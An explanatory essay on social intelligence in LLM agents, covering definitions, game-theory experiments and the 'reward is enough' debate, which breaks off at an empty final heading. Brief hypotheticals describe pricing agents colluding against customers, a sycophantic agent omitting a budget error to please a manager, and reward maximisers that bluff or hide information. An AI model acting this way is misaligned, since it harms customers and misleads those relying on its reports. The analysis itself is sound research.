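# Social intelligence in LLM agents: whether pursuing goals well is enough, and how to test sensitivity to social context

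## Goals, payoffs and social settings: the background

Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now send mail, make bookings and bargain with other people's software as well as answer questions. Social intelligence in such a system is, roughly, the ability to deal well with the people and agents around it, though researchers define the term in competing ways. For example, a manager might tell an agent to book the only large meeting room in a shared office building. If a rival firm wants the same room, the agent can fairly keep quiet about how badly its side needs it, open with a low offer and insist that the rival follow the booking rules exactly. These tactics look wrong if the room is wanted by a colleague with whom the agent will work for years. A decent agent would then ask what the colleague needs the room for, explain its own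 need, and perhaps give way this time.

The goal and the room are the same as before, but the agent will now meet the colleague again, so taking unfair advantage on Thursday may hurt it later. People also expect colleagues to be open with each other, and they would expect this even if this one were leaving the firm on Friday. An agent could account for the later consequences by calculating well, but it is much less clear that calculation also covers what colleagues owe each other. Is it enough, then, for an agent to pursue its goals well, or does good conduct among others take a separate sensitivity to the social setting? And if an agent does treat the colleague well, how could an observer find out what it was responding to?

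### Where an agent's goal comes from

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts what it does next. An LLM alone does not qualify, because it turns text into text and keeps nothing from one call to the next. A surrounding program, the "harness", makes it an agent. The harness writes the prompt (the text the model receives), reads the answer, carries out any action specified in the answer, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. In the meeting-room case, the system might read the calendar, find the clash, write to the colleague, read the reply, and book or release the room. An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions over several steps, often among other agents or people.

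An LLM agent's goal can be an instruction. In one game from *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tasks for AI models, the model plays a banker holding another player's investment and is told that "the goal for each player is to earn more". Some experimenters deliberately leave the goal out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents the rules and history of a game but no goal, so that any cooperation would have to come from the models themselves.

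A goal can also come from feedback from the environment. After each step, the harness reports how many points the last action earned, and the model adjusts. This feedback changes only the text the model reads. In training, developers change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the resulting tendencies persist in every later conversation. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) deliberately instilled preferences this way through fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. An agent prompted to earn more may therefore also have a trained habit of being considerate, and both will affect its behavior.

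This complicates any experiment that uses points as rewards. In an economics laboratory, points stand for cash. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents* reuses instructions written for human subjects, which include the sentence "These points are worth money." That sentence is false when copied into a prompt, because nobody pays the model.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, choose between pairs of outcomes, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a mock competition whose sponsor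 would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. A blind panel of LLM judges compared work done for outcomes near the top of a model's own ranking with work done for outcomes near the bottom. It preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The panel could detect differences in effort, since work from prompts that plainly urged the model to do well won 76.8% of comparisons.

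A model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks high. Writing an essay is different from making a move in a game, and a model may well pick the bigger number when a prompt offers a direct choice. But an agent does not necessarily care about a score in a prompt. A *payoff* is what an agent gains or loses from an outcome under the rules of the situation, and experiments are needed to show whether the agent's conduct tracks it.

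The *incentive structure* is how payoffs depend on what each participant does, including how long the interaction lasts and who can see whose actions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) kept the rule for points the same but varied those two features, making agents' choices public or anonymous and the end of the game certain or uncertain. *Social context* consists of the features other than payoffs that matter for how to treat others: relationships, roles, norms, promises and expectations. In the colleague example, the years of future bookings are part of the incentive structure, and her being a colleague is part of the social context.

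### Instrumental rationality

Philosophers call pursuing goals well "instrumental rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. More fully, instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs, whatever the goals are. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows which button will start it is perfectly coherent in pressing it. Some philosophers, in a tradition associated with Hume, think practical rationality contains nothing more than instrumental rationality. Others think a person can have reason to drop an end, however much she wants it.

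Most choices have uncertain results, and expected utility theory is the usual way to handle them. An outcome's *utility* is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the products. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*:

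EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Under the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total. Suppose the agent can either demand the room for the whole afternoon or propose to split the afternoon. Getting the whole afternoon is worth 10 to the agent, and the demand succeeds half the time. A split is worth 6, and the other side accepts it nine times in ten. A refusal is worth 0. Demanding has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and proposing the split has 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent should propose the split.

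The formula doesn't require selfishness. If the agent also wants the colleague to get her work done, its utilities include that preference, and the sum is calculated the same way.

Utility is also different from money or points. Bernoulli observed in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. The gamble averages 10,000 ducats for both men, but the loss would hurt the pauper far more. The choices of recent language models often don't reflect this difference. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was cautious, and was indifferent between the two when the sure amount was about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at about 9.5, which the researchers count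 as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models also treated a gamble purely as numbers, whether the prize was money, game tokens or computer processors. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, as it was more cautious and more responsive to what was at stake.

This is slightly odd given Zhou and Ackerman's result, although the two groups tested largely different models. Models calculate with a quantity as though nothing else mattered, yet they do not try harder when offered an outcome they favour. A recent model that makes the selfish move in a game may be treating the game as an arithmetic problem.

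### Two games

Much of the evidence on how LLM agents treat each other comes from small games borrowed from economics. A game here is any situation in which one participant's best choice depends on what others do. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) explains that games appeal to researchers because a player has to understand the situation, infer what the others will do and respond suitably, and researchers can evaluate the response with exact mathematics.

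Two concepts are central to that mathematics. A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The same choice arises when two agents book a shared room for their teams. Each can reserve only the hours its team needs (cooperate) or block the room all week just in case (defect). In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

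| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If it defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more either way, which means it *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same holds for the other agent, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to cooperation alone would fall from 1 to 0, and in every other outcome at least one agent would gain by switching to defection.

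The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma arises whenever the payoff for defecting alone (here 5) is higher than for mutual cooperation (3), which is higher than for mutual defection (1), which is higher than for cooperating alone (0). When the same pair plays repeatedly, these particular values also make steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 a round.

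In the theory, a promise to cooperate cannot save the two agents from mutual defection. Even if one agent is sure that the other will keep its word, defecting still earns it 5 instead of 3, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* classes such promises as "cheap talk". A promise with no penalty for breaking it changes none of the payoffs in the table. Most people would still say that it changes how one ought to act, so promises are useful to vary in an experiment.

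The public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. Four agents hold 10 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whoever paid in. Since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4, an agent that contributes c tokens ends with

payoff = 10 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

A contributed token costs its giver 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The group as a whole turns the same token into 1.6. If each agent gives everything or nothing, the payoffs are these:

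| Number of others who give all 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give all 10** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| **Keep all 10** | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

Keeping the tokens earns 6 more in every column, so four self-interested agents give nothing and finish with 10 each, when they could have had 16. Both games are *social dilemmas*, in which each participant gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. This holds only if the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, as *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) shows for the game in which players either contribute or do not. If the multiplier is below 1, contributing shrinks the group's total, and if it is above the number of players, the dilemma disappears because players get back more than they contribute.

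LLM agents play such games through text. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), each agent's prompt contained the rules, worked examples of payoffs, the current round number and everyone's earlier moves, and the agents knew in advance that there would be ten rounds. Experiments also differ widely in how much of a contributed token returns to its giver. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.6 with seven agents, so the return was about 0.23 when all seven shared one pot. The return was 0.3 in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, and *Coopshift* (2026) ran games with returns from 0.4 to 0.8. An agent that gives half its tokens at a return of 0.8 sacrifices much less than one that gives half at 0.23, so raw contribution rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

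Neither argument for defecting assumes that the players are selfish, because a payoff in game theory is a utility, which represents everything the player cares about. The *Game Theory* entry gives the example of two saintly charity workers, each devoted to feeding the children of a different city, who can face a prisoner's dilemma though neither is self-interested. The arguments do assume that the stated payoffs leave out nothing the player cares about. An agent might count the other's points as fully as its own. It would then value mutual cooperation at 6, either lopsided outcome at 5 and mutual defection at 2, so its best response would be to cooperate whatever the other does. Its utilities therefore don't form a prisoner's dilemma, even though the points do. An LLM agent that cooperates in a game played for points may have missed the dominance argument, or it may have understood the argument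 but have goals besides points.

### Models that reason before they answer

How readily an agent finds the dominance argument depends partly on how its model produces an answer. A model that answers directly goes from the prompt to its choice with little or no working in between. Users found early on that they could get such models to write out intermediate steps, sometimes just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A *reasoning model* is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Developers typically train it with reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt problems in mathematics or programming, where they can check the result, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

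Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could still compare direct models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series. That comparison has become harder. When Mikaelson and colleagues examined the leading models of late 2026, they had to drop their comparison of models with and without reasoning because several no longer let users turn reasoning off.

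## What social intelligence means

Whether pursuing goals well is enough for social intelligence depends partly on how the term is defined. Psychologists have argued about the definition for a century, and researchers who build AI agents have adopted several of their proposals. A tactful person who gets things done is socially intelligent under all of these definitions, but a con artist, a bully, or a kind person who keeps making things worse would qualify under some and not others.

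### Wisdom in human relations

Most later work starts from *Intelligence and Its Uses*, a magazine article by the American psychologist Thorndike (1920), which sorted intelligence by what it deals with. Mechanical intelligence deals with things such as boats and lathes, abstract intelligence with symbols such as words and numbers, and social intelligence with people. Thorndike defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", that is, "to act wisely in human relations". He observed that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of it.

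The ability to understand people does not always come with the ability to manage them. Someone may see exactly why a meeting has gone wrong and still make it worse when she speaks. Thorndike's definition of social intelligence included both abilities. In *Social Intelligence*, Weis and Süß (2005) reviewed the definitions that followed his and found only one that also included both. The rest covered only one, such as getting along with others or judging their feelings and motives correctly.

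The word "wisely" is harder to interpret because it can mean either effectively or morally well. Thorndike's examples favour the first reading. He wrote that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a "confidence man", but would need "certain accessory traits" to make a parish priest. He also listed honesty, loyalty and co-operativeness among the desirable qualities whose relation to intelligence psychologists could study, which suggests that he did not consider them part of it. Reading "wisely" in its everyday sense therefore makes the definition stricter than he seems to have intended.

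Thorndike doubted that a paper test could measure social intelligence. He considered showing children photographs of women's faces and asking which woman was worried, or which one they would ask for help, but he suspected that pictures could not safely replace real people. He thought a proper test required responding to real people and having time to adapt to them. Experiments in which LLM agents exchange messages over many rounds meet part of that requirement, though the agents usually have no face or voice.

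### A set of abilities

Other psychologists divided social intelligence into abilities that they could test separately. Weis and Süß proposed five for people. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) adapted the list for machines and added a sixth, interaction.

| Ability | Weis and Süß | Mathur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Noticing socially relevant information quickly | Perceiving such information through the senses, e.g. tension in body language |
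| **Understanding or reasoning** | Interpreting what people express and what a situation implies | Interpreting social cues and drawing inferences with common sense |
| **Memory** | Storing and recalling social information, e.g. names and faces | Storing and recalling knowledge about oneself and others |
| **Creativity** | Producing many different readings of a situation, or solutions to it | Reasoning about how a social situation might have been different |
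| **Knowledge** | Know-how that people cannot teach or recall explicitly | Facts as well as norms |
| **Interaction** | (not included) | Engaging with others so that each side keeps adjusting to the other |

A language model that can recite an etiquette manual has social knowledge in the sense Mathur and colleagues use, but reciting it is not evidence of social knowledge in Weis and Süß's sense, which shows only in what someone does.

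Weis and Süß also model the abilities as only one influence on behaviour, alongside values, norms, moods, personality, aims and the demands of the situation. Two agents with identical abilities could therefore treat the same colleague very differently because their aims differ, and a test of the abilities would not reveal that difference in aims.

It is unclear whether the tests measure something distinctively social. Weis and Süß describe a 1995 experiment by Wong and colleagues in which social perception correlated at 0.67 with academic ability, but only at 0.54 with how well participants handled a first conversation with someone of the opposite sex. In a 1984 experiment by Frederiksen and colleagues, participants played a doctor interviewing a patient, and their performance had few substantial correlations with academic ability, some of which were negative. Written tests overlap most with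 academic ability, which is a reason for caution about language models, because they do best on written tests.

Other psychologists, following Cantor and Kihlstrom, define social intelligence as the knowledge about the social world that a person uses to solve the problems of their own life. Greenspan's encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* explains that, under this definition, one can call social intelligence high or low only from that person's own standpoint. That standard is awkward to apply to an LLM agent, whose goals come from its instructions and training.

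### Performance among other agents

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) complain that the usual tests of social intelligence do not follow from any definition. Recognising oneself in a mirror, for instance, became a test because researchers associated it with social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo wanted a definition that leads directly to a measurement, so they based theirs on performance. They define an agent as socially intelligent to the extent that it earns high rewards in environments that contain other agents.

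This definition deliberately excludes anyone who is sociable but ineffective. Generosity, openness and extroversion count only if they improve the agent's results, because otherwise a tester would again be measuring traits that people merely associate with social intelligence. The definition also fits the "reward is enough" hypothesis that maximising reward could by itself produce every ability that intelligence involves.

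In slightly simplified notation, the social intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) Σ_i w(i, μ) Σ_l w(l) × R_i(μ, l, π)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game with its rules, and i is the position that the agent π takes in it. The line-up l consists of the co-players in the other positions, and R_i is the average reward π can expect in position i with those co-players. The weights w set how much each environment, position and line-up counts. The score is the sum of the expected rewards over every combination of environment, position and line-up, each multiplied by its weights.

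The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the same pair plays the prisoner's dilemma many times, with the payoffs used earlier, and there are two kinds of co-player. Pushovers always cooperate, while reciprocators cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. An agent that always defects averages 5 against pushovers and, in a long game, about 1 against reciprocators. An agent that always cooperates averages 3 against both. If pushovers have a share p of the weight, the defector scores about 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so it ranks as more socially intelligent than the cooperator only when p is above one half. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept this consequence and call social intelligence a relative property, which has no value until someone specifies the other agents.

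The definition has two versions. Competitive social intelligence is the capability to perform best where agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence is the capability to perform best where they share rewards. Agents share rewards when they are on the same team, meaning that they receive identical rewards at every step. Noughts and crosses has two teams of one player each, and a robot football match has two teams of five. Many environments call for both capabilities. Two players in a purely competitive game may also form an alliance against a third, though each treats its ally as a means to its own ends.

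An environment can also contain several agents without being social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two identical mazes with one agent in each. A designer could link the rewards so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, or so that both receive the average of their results. Neither agent knows that the other exists, so finding the way out takes the same skill as it would if each were alone, even though the linked rewards make the environment look competitive or cooperative.

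They therefore look for two kinds of dependency. *Action dependency* is the degree to which an agent's own actions change when its co-players change. To measure it, run the agent with one line-up u and again with a different line-up v, and compare what it does. The result is a weighted average over all such pairs:

AD(π) = Σ w(u) w(v) × Δ(A_u, A_v) ÷ Σ w(u) w(v)

A_u is the set of actions the agent takes with line-up u, and Δ measures how much two such sets differ. In the simplest version, Δ is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 otherwise. *Reward dependency* has the same form but compares the agent's expected average rewards instead of its actions.

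Both reward dependency and action dependency are needed because either can occur alone. In the mazes with averaged rewards, a slow partner lowers an agent's reward but doesn't change how the agent acts, so there is reward dependency without action dependency. When two agents chat while each works for a fixed fee, there can be action dependency without reward dependency, since each may write something new to every partner but always earns the same. The dependencies also vary with the agent. The agent that always defects has an action dependency of 0 among pushovers and reciprocators, although its rewards vary greatly with whom it meets.

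Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo examined five familiar games against these standards and judged none valid as a test of social intelligence. The prisoner's dilemma gives players no team to cooperate with, and some simple strategies can force bad results on an opponent, however intelligent it is. Matching pennies, a guessing game about two coins, is purely competitive. Robot football requires teamwork, but also predicting how a ball will move. In Pac-Man and a similar pursuit game, the prey has no chance against capable hunters, whatever it does. One attractive feature of the prisoner's dilemma is that the players' own actions determine whether their rewards rise together or at each other's expense.

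A high score in one such game is therefore weak evidence of general social intelligence. Experimenters can still use the game to test whether an agent behaves differently when they change only one feature of the situation.

### Social sensitivity

*Social sensitivity* means changing one's behavior when a socially relevant feature of the situation changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. In the meeting-room example, a socially sensitive agent bargains hard with the rival firm but is open with the colleague, and it treats the colleague the same whether her name comes first or second in the calendar. Each half of the definition is trivial to satisfy alone, since an agent that reacts to every change of wording satisfies the first and an agent that always does the same thing satisfies the second.

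Action dependency resembles the responsive half, but it concerns only who the co-players are, and a promise or a role can change while the co-players stay the same. It also includes differences in conduct that have no good reason. For example, an agent that cooperated only with partners who wrote their first message in capitals could have high action dependency and very little social sensitivity.

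The tester has to decide which features of the context are relevant. Norms vary with the setting. Mathur and colleagues give the examples of silence in a library and yelling at a hockey match. The theory of appropriateness, which ties proper conduct to what a community expects in a given situation, is one attempt at a general answer. Clear cases are enough for a first test, since hardly anyone thinks that breaking a promise and changing a font matter equally. The tester also has to say in advance which way conduct should change, because an agent that becomes more ruthless once a partner trusts it has also changed its conduct in response to context.

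The term "social intelligence" has an older use in psychology. Weis and Süß describe a questionnaire, the Social Skills Inventory, in which people report on their own social sensitivity. Those who scored high also tended to be shy, tense and apprehensive. Reporting sensitivity is different from behaving sensitively, and no self-report from a person or a model can establish that they behave sensitively.

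### Five hard cases

Are the people and software agents in these five cases socially intelligent? A con artist befriends lonely pensioners and talks them out of their savings. A kind helper sees that a colleague is upset, drops her own work and gives advice so clumsy that the colleague feels worse. A bully threatens everyone he deals with and always gets his way. A visitor tips a waiter in a country where tipping is an insult, and nobody has told her. The software agents that set prices for several competing shops cooperate smoothly to keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

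| | Thorndike | Component abilities | Performance | Social sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Con artist** | Yes, if "wisely" means effectively | Yes | Yes | In part |
| **Kind, inept helper** | No | In part | No | Yes |
| **Bully who always wins** | Yes, if "wisely" means effectively | Not necessarily | Yes, among people who give in | No |
| **Visitor** | Yes, given time to adapt | Yes, except for local knowledge | Depends on the weight of unfamiliar settings | Yes, once she knows the norm |
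| **Colluding agents** | Yes, if "wisely" means effectively | Yes | Yes | Only towards each other |

The con artist has every ability on the component lists, which leave out aims. The money he takes counts as reward like any other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their properties give no information about misleading opponents, so checking an environment against them would not show a tester whether deceit earned the reward. The con artist is only partly socially sensitive. He adapts skilfully to each victim's loneliness and suspicions, but his promise to repay the money has no effect on whether he repays it.

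The helper has the opposite problem. She changed her behavior in the right direction because her colleague was upset, but she lacked the skill to help. Her case shows that social intelligence requires *task competence* as well as social sensitivity. Task competence is the ability to carry out the steps needed to reach a goal, including the goal of comforting someone.

The bully is like an agent that always defects. He does well among pushovers, but his score falls as the share of reciprocators grows. He may have few of the component abilities, since it takes little insight into other people to use a threat that works on all of them. He also fails the sensitivity test most clearly, because he treats a friend, a stranger and someone who has just done him a favour the same way.

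The visitor's mistake is weak evidence of her general abilities. Weis and Süß point out that any assessment of social knowledge depends on the values and standards of a culture, so a considerate person may score poorly on a test written in another country. A fair test of her sensitivity would involve telling her the norm and then checking whether she followed it. The same goes for an LLM agent, which cannot respond to a norm that was in neither its training nor its prompt.

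The colluding agents raise the question of whose interests count. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, treat a group as an agent if its members share goals and act together. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve specific goals in a wide range of environments. This definition excludes the choice of the highest goals, so a successful cartel counts as an intelligent group. The performance formula has a similar gap. It adds up only the rewards of the agent being evaluated, so the customers' losses don't affect the result unless the customers can retaliate.

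Bingley and colleagues are mainly interested in the more flexible ability to switch between acting alone and acting as a group member as the situation demands. In their example, survivors of a plane crash on an island work together to get home, but one of them can leave the group if the rest decide to stay for good. A shop's agent with this ability could leave the cartel, but it would have a reason to leave only if doing so served its own goals.

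More precise wording would not remove all these disagreements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes behaviour and evaluates it. In Thorndike's definition, the evaluative word is "wisely". In the performance definition, the choice of rewards and weights is evaluative, because a tester who gives most of the weight to pushovers has decided that skill at exploiting them is worth measuring. Social sensitivity also involves a judgement about which features are relevant, but that judgement is easy to see because an experimenter has to state it before running the test.

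### Traits that resemble social sensitivity

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. In one common test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose the word that describes what each person pictured is thinking or feeling. *Speaking out of turn*, a study of video conferencing, used this test to measure what it called social perceptiveness. The con artist would probably do well on the test, because knowing that someone is lonely doesn't determine what a person does about it. An agent can also respond to a social feature with hardly any such inference, for example by joining the back of a queue.

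Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use anticipation as a rough proxy for theory of mind. In competitive settings, they measure it as half the difference between the reward an agent earns against a given opponent and the reward it earns against one that moves at random. This measure can give a positive score to an agent that predicts nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that always defects earns 5 a round against an opponent that always cooperates and an average of 3 against a random one, so it appears to benefit from anticipation. Predicting others and adapting to them need separate tests.

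Altruism, a willingness to give something up for someone else's benefit, is different from sensitivity to social context. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values the other player's points as much as its own cooperates even if the other player has just broken a promise to it. This is generous, but it ignores the context. An agent that politely refuses to show a rival its budget, but shows it to a partner who has a right to see it, may be sensitive to context without giving anything up.

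Politeness is about manner, so a polite message can still be inconsiderate. Debt-collection software can include "please" in every message and still send one to a widow on the day of her husband's funeral. Shouting is usually impolite, but in an emergency it may be the considerate thing to do.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is the trait most easily mistaken for sensitivity, because a sycophantic agent pays close attention to the user. Suppose a manager asks an agent to check a budget that contains an error, and mentions that he is proud of it. His pride is a good reason to word the criticism gently, but it has no bearing on whether the figures add up, so a sensitive agent would still report the error. An agent that leaves the error out to please him fails the second half of the definition, because it lets his feelings change something they are irrelevant to.

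## The case that pursuing goals well is enough

An agent that will share a meeting room with a colleague for years has a selfish reason to treat her well. If it misleads her about how badly its side needs the room, she may find out and stop letting it have the room. Some researchers think all of social intelligence can arise from selfish reasons like this one.

The argument starts from the fact that other people and agents can help an agent reach its goals or get in its way. An agent that pursues its goals well enough will therefore learn to predict and influence others, and to cooperate with them when that serves its goals. On this view, social intelligence is just doing those things well, so the agent needs nothing further, such as a separate concern for others or a sense of what behavior suits the setting. Hardly anyone disputes that other people matter to an agent's success, but it is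 less obvious that an agent good at pursuing goals would always learn to cooperate, or that nothing would be missing if it did.

### Social skill as a by-product of reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made this argument about intelligence as a whole. They use the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to maximise the total over time. They hypothesise that all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including social intelligence, can be understood as serving to maximise this kind of total. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to remember where it buried its nuts and bluff about where they are so that others don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would do better if it could persuade young children to make less mess. Even a reward of one point per round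 pebble might lead an agent to talk people into helping and eventually to build a pebble-collecting corporation. None of these goals is social, but the agent can't reach them efficiently without dealing with other people or animals.

Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment. They compare someone whose behaviour depends on how the agent treated them before to a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. If the agent can't tell in advance what kind of partner it will meet, it has to behave in a way that works tolerably well with all of them. If its partners are also learning to beat it, it may have to bluff, hide information or act unpredictably.

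Game theorists often define social intelligence as finding an equilibrium, but Silver and colleagues think maximising reward can do better. A reward maximiser takes advantage of other people's actual habits, including their mistakes. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins a penny if the two coins match and loses one if they don't. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time and breaks even on average. But if the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, the player who wants a match can always show heads and win an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies a round.

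Silver and colleagues claim that social abilities will appear even when the reward is for something else. They set aside the trivial version of the hypothesis, that a designer can in principle produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. If developers reward an agent for keeping promises and it then keeps them, they have shown only that reward can teach promise-keeping. To support the stronger claim, they would need an agent that keeps promises because doing so gets it more pebbles, or more hours in the meeting room. Someone who answers every counterexample by adding the missing consideration to the reward is defending the trivial version, because the designer is then supplying the social standard.

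The main evidence in *Reward is enough* comes from games such as Go. The program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and from this alone it learned new openings and how to play safe when ahead. But Go is a purely competitive game for two players who don't talk, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about cooperation. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the natural world. They also don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they conjecture, rather than show, that learning agents would become intelligent in practice.

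Critics replied quickly. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to relying on a single number. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that maximising reward explains social intelligence, and traces the idea to economists' picture of people as self-interested calculators and to a radical form of behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had tried to distance themselves from behaviourism by pointing out that their agents can build and use an internal state.

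### When cooperation pays a selfish agent

*Reward is enough* leaves open when a reward maximiser would cooperate. The political scientist Axelrod (1984) had already worked this out for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Here, a player earns 5 for defecting alone (T, the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (R, the reward), 1 for mutual defection (P, the punishment) and 0 for cooperating alone (S, the sucker's payoff). In a single game, defection earns more whatever the other player does. But if the two will meet again, a player's move can also change what the other does later.

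Axelrod adds up payoffs over time by counting each round w times as much as the round before it, where w is between 0 and 1. A payoff two rounds from now therefore counts w² times as much as the same payoff now. The weight is low if the relationship is likely to end soon or if the player is impatient.

Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates with this partner earns

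R + wR + w²R + … = R ÷ (1 − w).

An agent that defects gets T once. The partner then defects in every later round, so the agent's best reply is to keep defecting and collect P each time:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP ÷ (1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good if R ÷ (1 − w) ≥ T + wP ÷ (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T − wT + wP, and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. The agent gains nothing by waiting and defecting later, because it faces the same comparison in every round. The totals for three values of w are:

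| Weight on the next round (w) | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| **0.5** | 6 | 6 |
| **0.9** | 30 | 14 |

If w is simply the chance of meeting again, a value of 0.5 means the pair can expect two meetings in total. With a partner this unforgiving, even a purely selfish agent needs to expect only a little future interaction for cooperation to be worthwhile.

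A more forgiving partner needs a longer interaction to make steady cooperation the agent's best choice. The reciprocators described earlier use a copying strategy called *tit for tat*, which an agent can exploit every second round by alternating between defection and cooperation. Alternating beats steady cooperation unless w is at least (T − R) ÷ (R − S), which is two thirds here.

Forgiveness has advantages too. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit for tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, won. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, all submitted by people who knew the first result. Permanent retaliation did poorly with many programs because it never cooperated again with partners that defected occasionally but would have gone back to cooperating. But tit for tat isn't best against every field of competitors.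 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication two decades later.

Axelrod's most striking real case is trench warfare in the First World War. Between large battles, soldiers on both sides often avoided harming each other much, against their commanders' orders. They could easily have shelled the enemy's ration wagons, but then the enemy would have shelled theirs. Axelrod attributes this restraint to the static front, which kept the same small units facing each other for long periods. In a mobile war, a unit would meet a different enemy each time and have no reason to hold back. If he is right, incentives were enough to produce cooperation between enemies who had no liking for each other.

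Pursuing goals well makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone else always defects, an agent does best to defect too, no matter how many rounds remain. The encyclopedia also describes a "folk theorem", which implies that repeated play has equilibria with any rate of mutual cooperation, from never to always. A group of agents that are all excellent at pursuing their goals could therefore get stuck in mutual defection.

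A small cluster of cooperators can sometimes get a group out of mutual defection. With w at 0.9, two tit-for-tat players each earn 30 when they meet each other and 9 against a constant defector, while constant defectors earn 10 with each other. If a share p of the tit-for-tat players' meetings are with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than the defectors' 10 once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

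### Strangers, hidden acts and powerless partners

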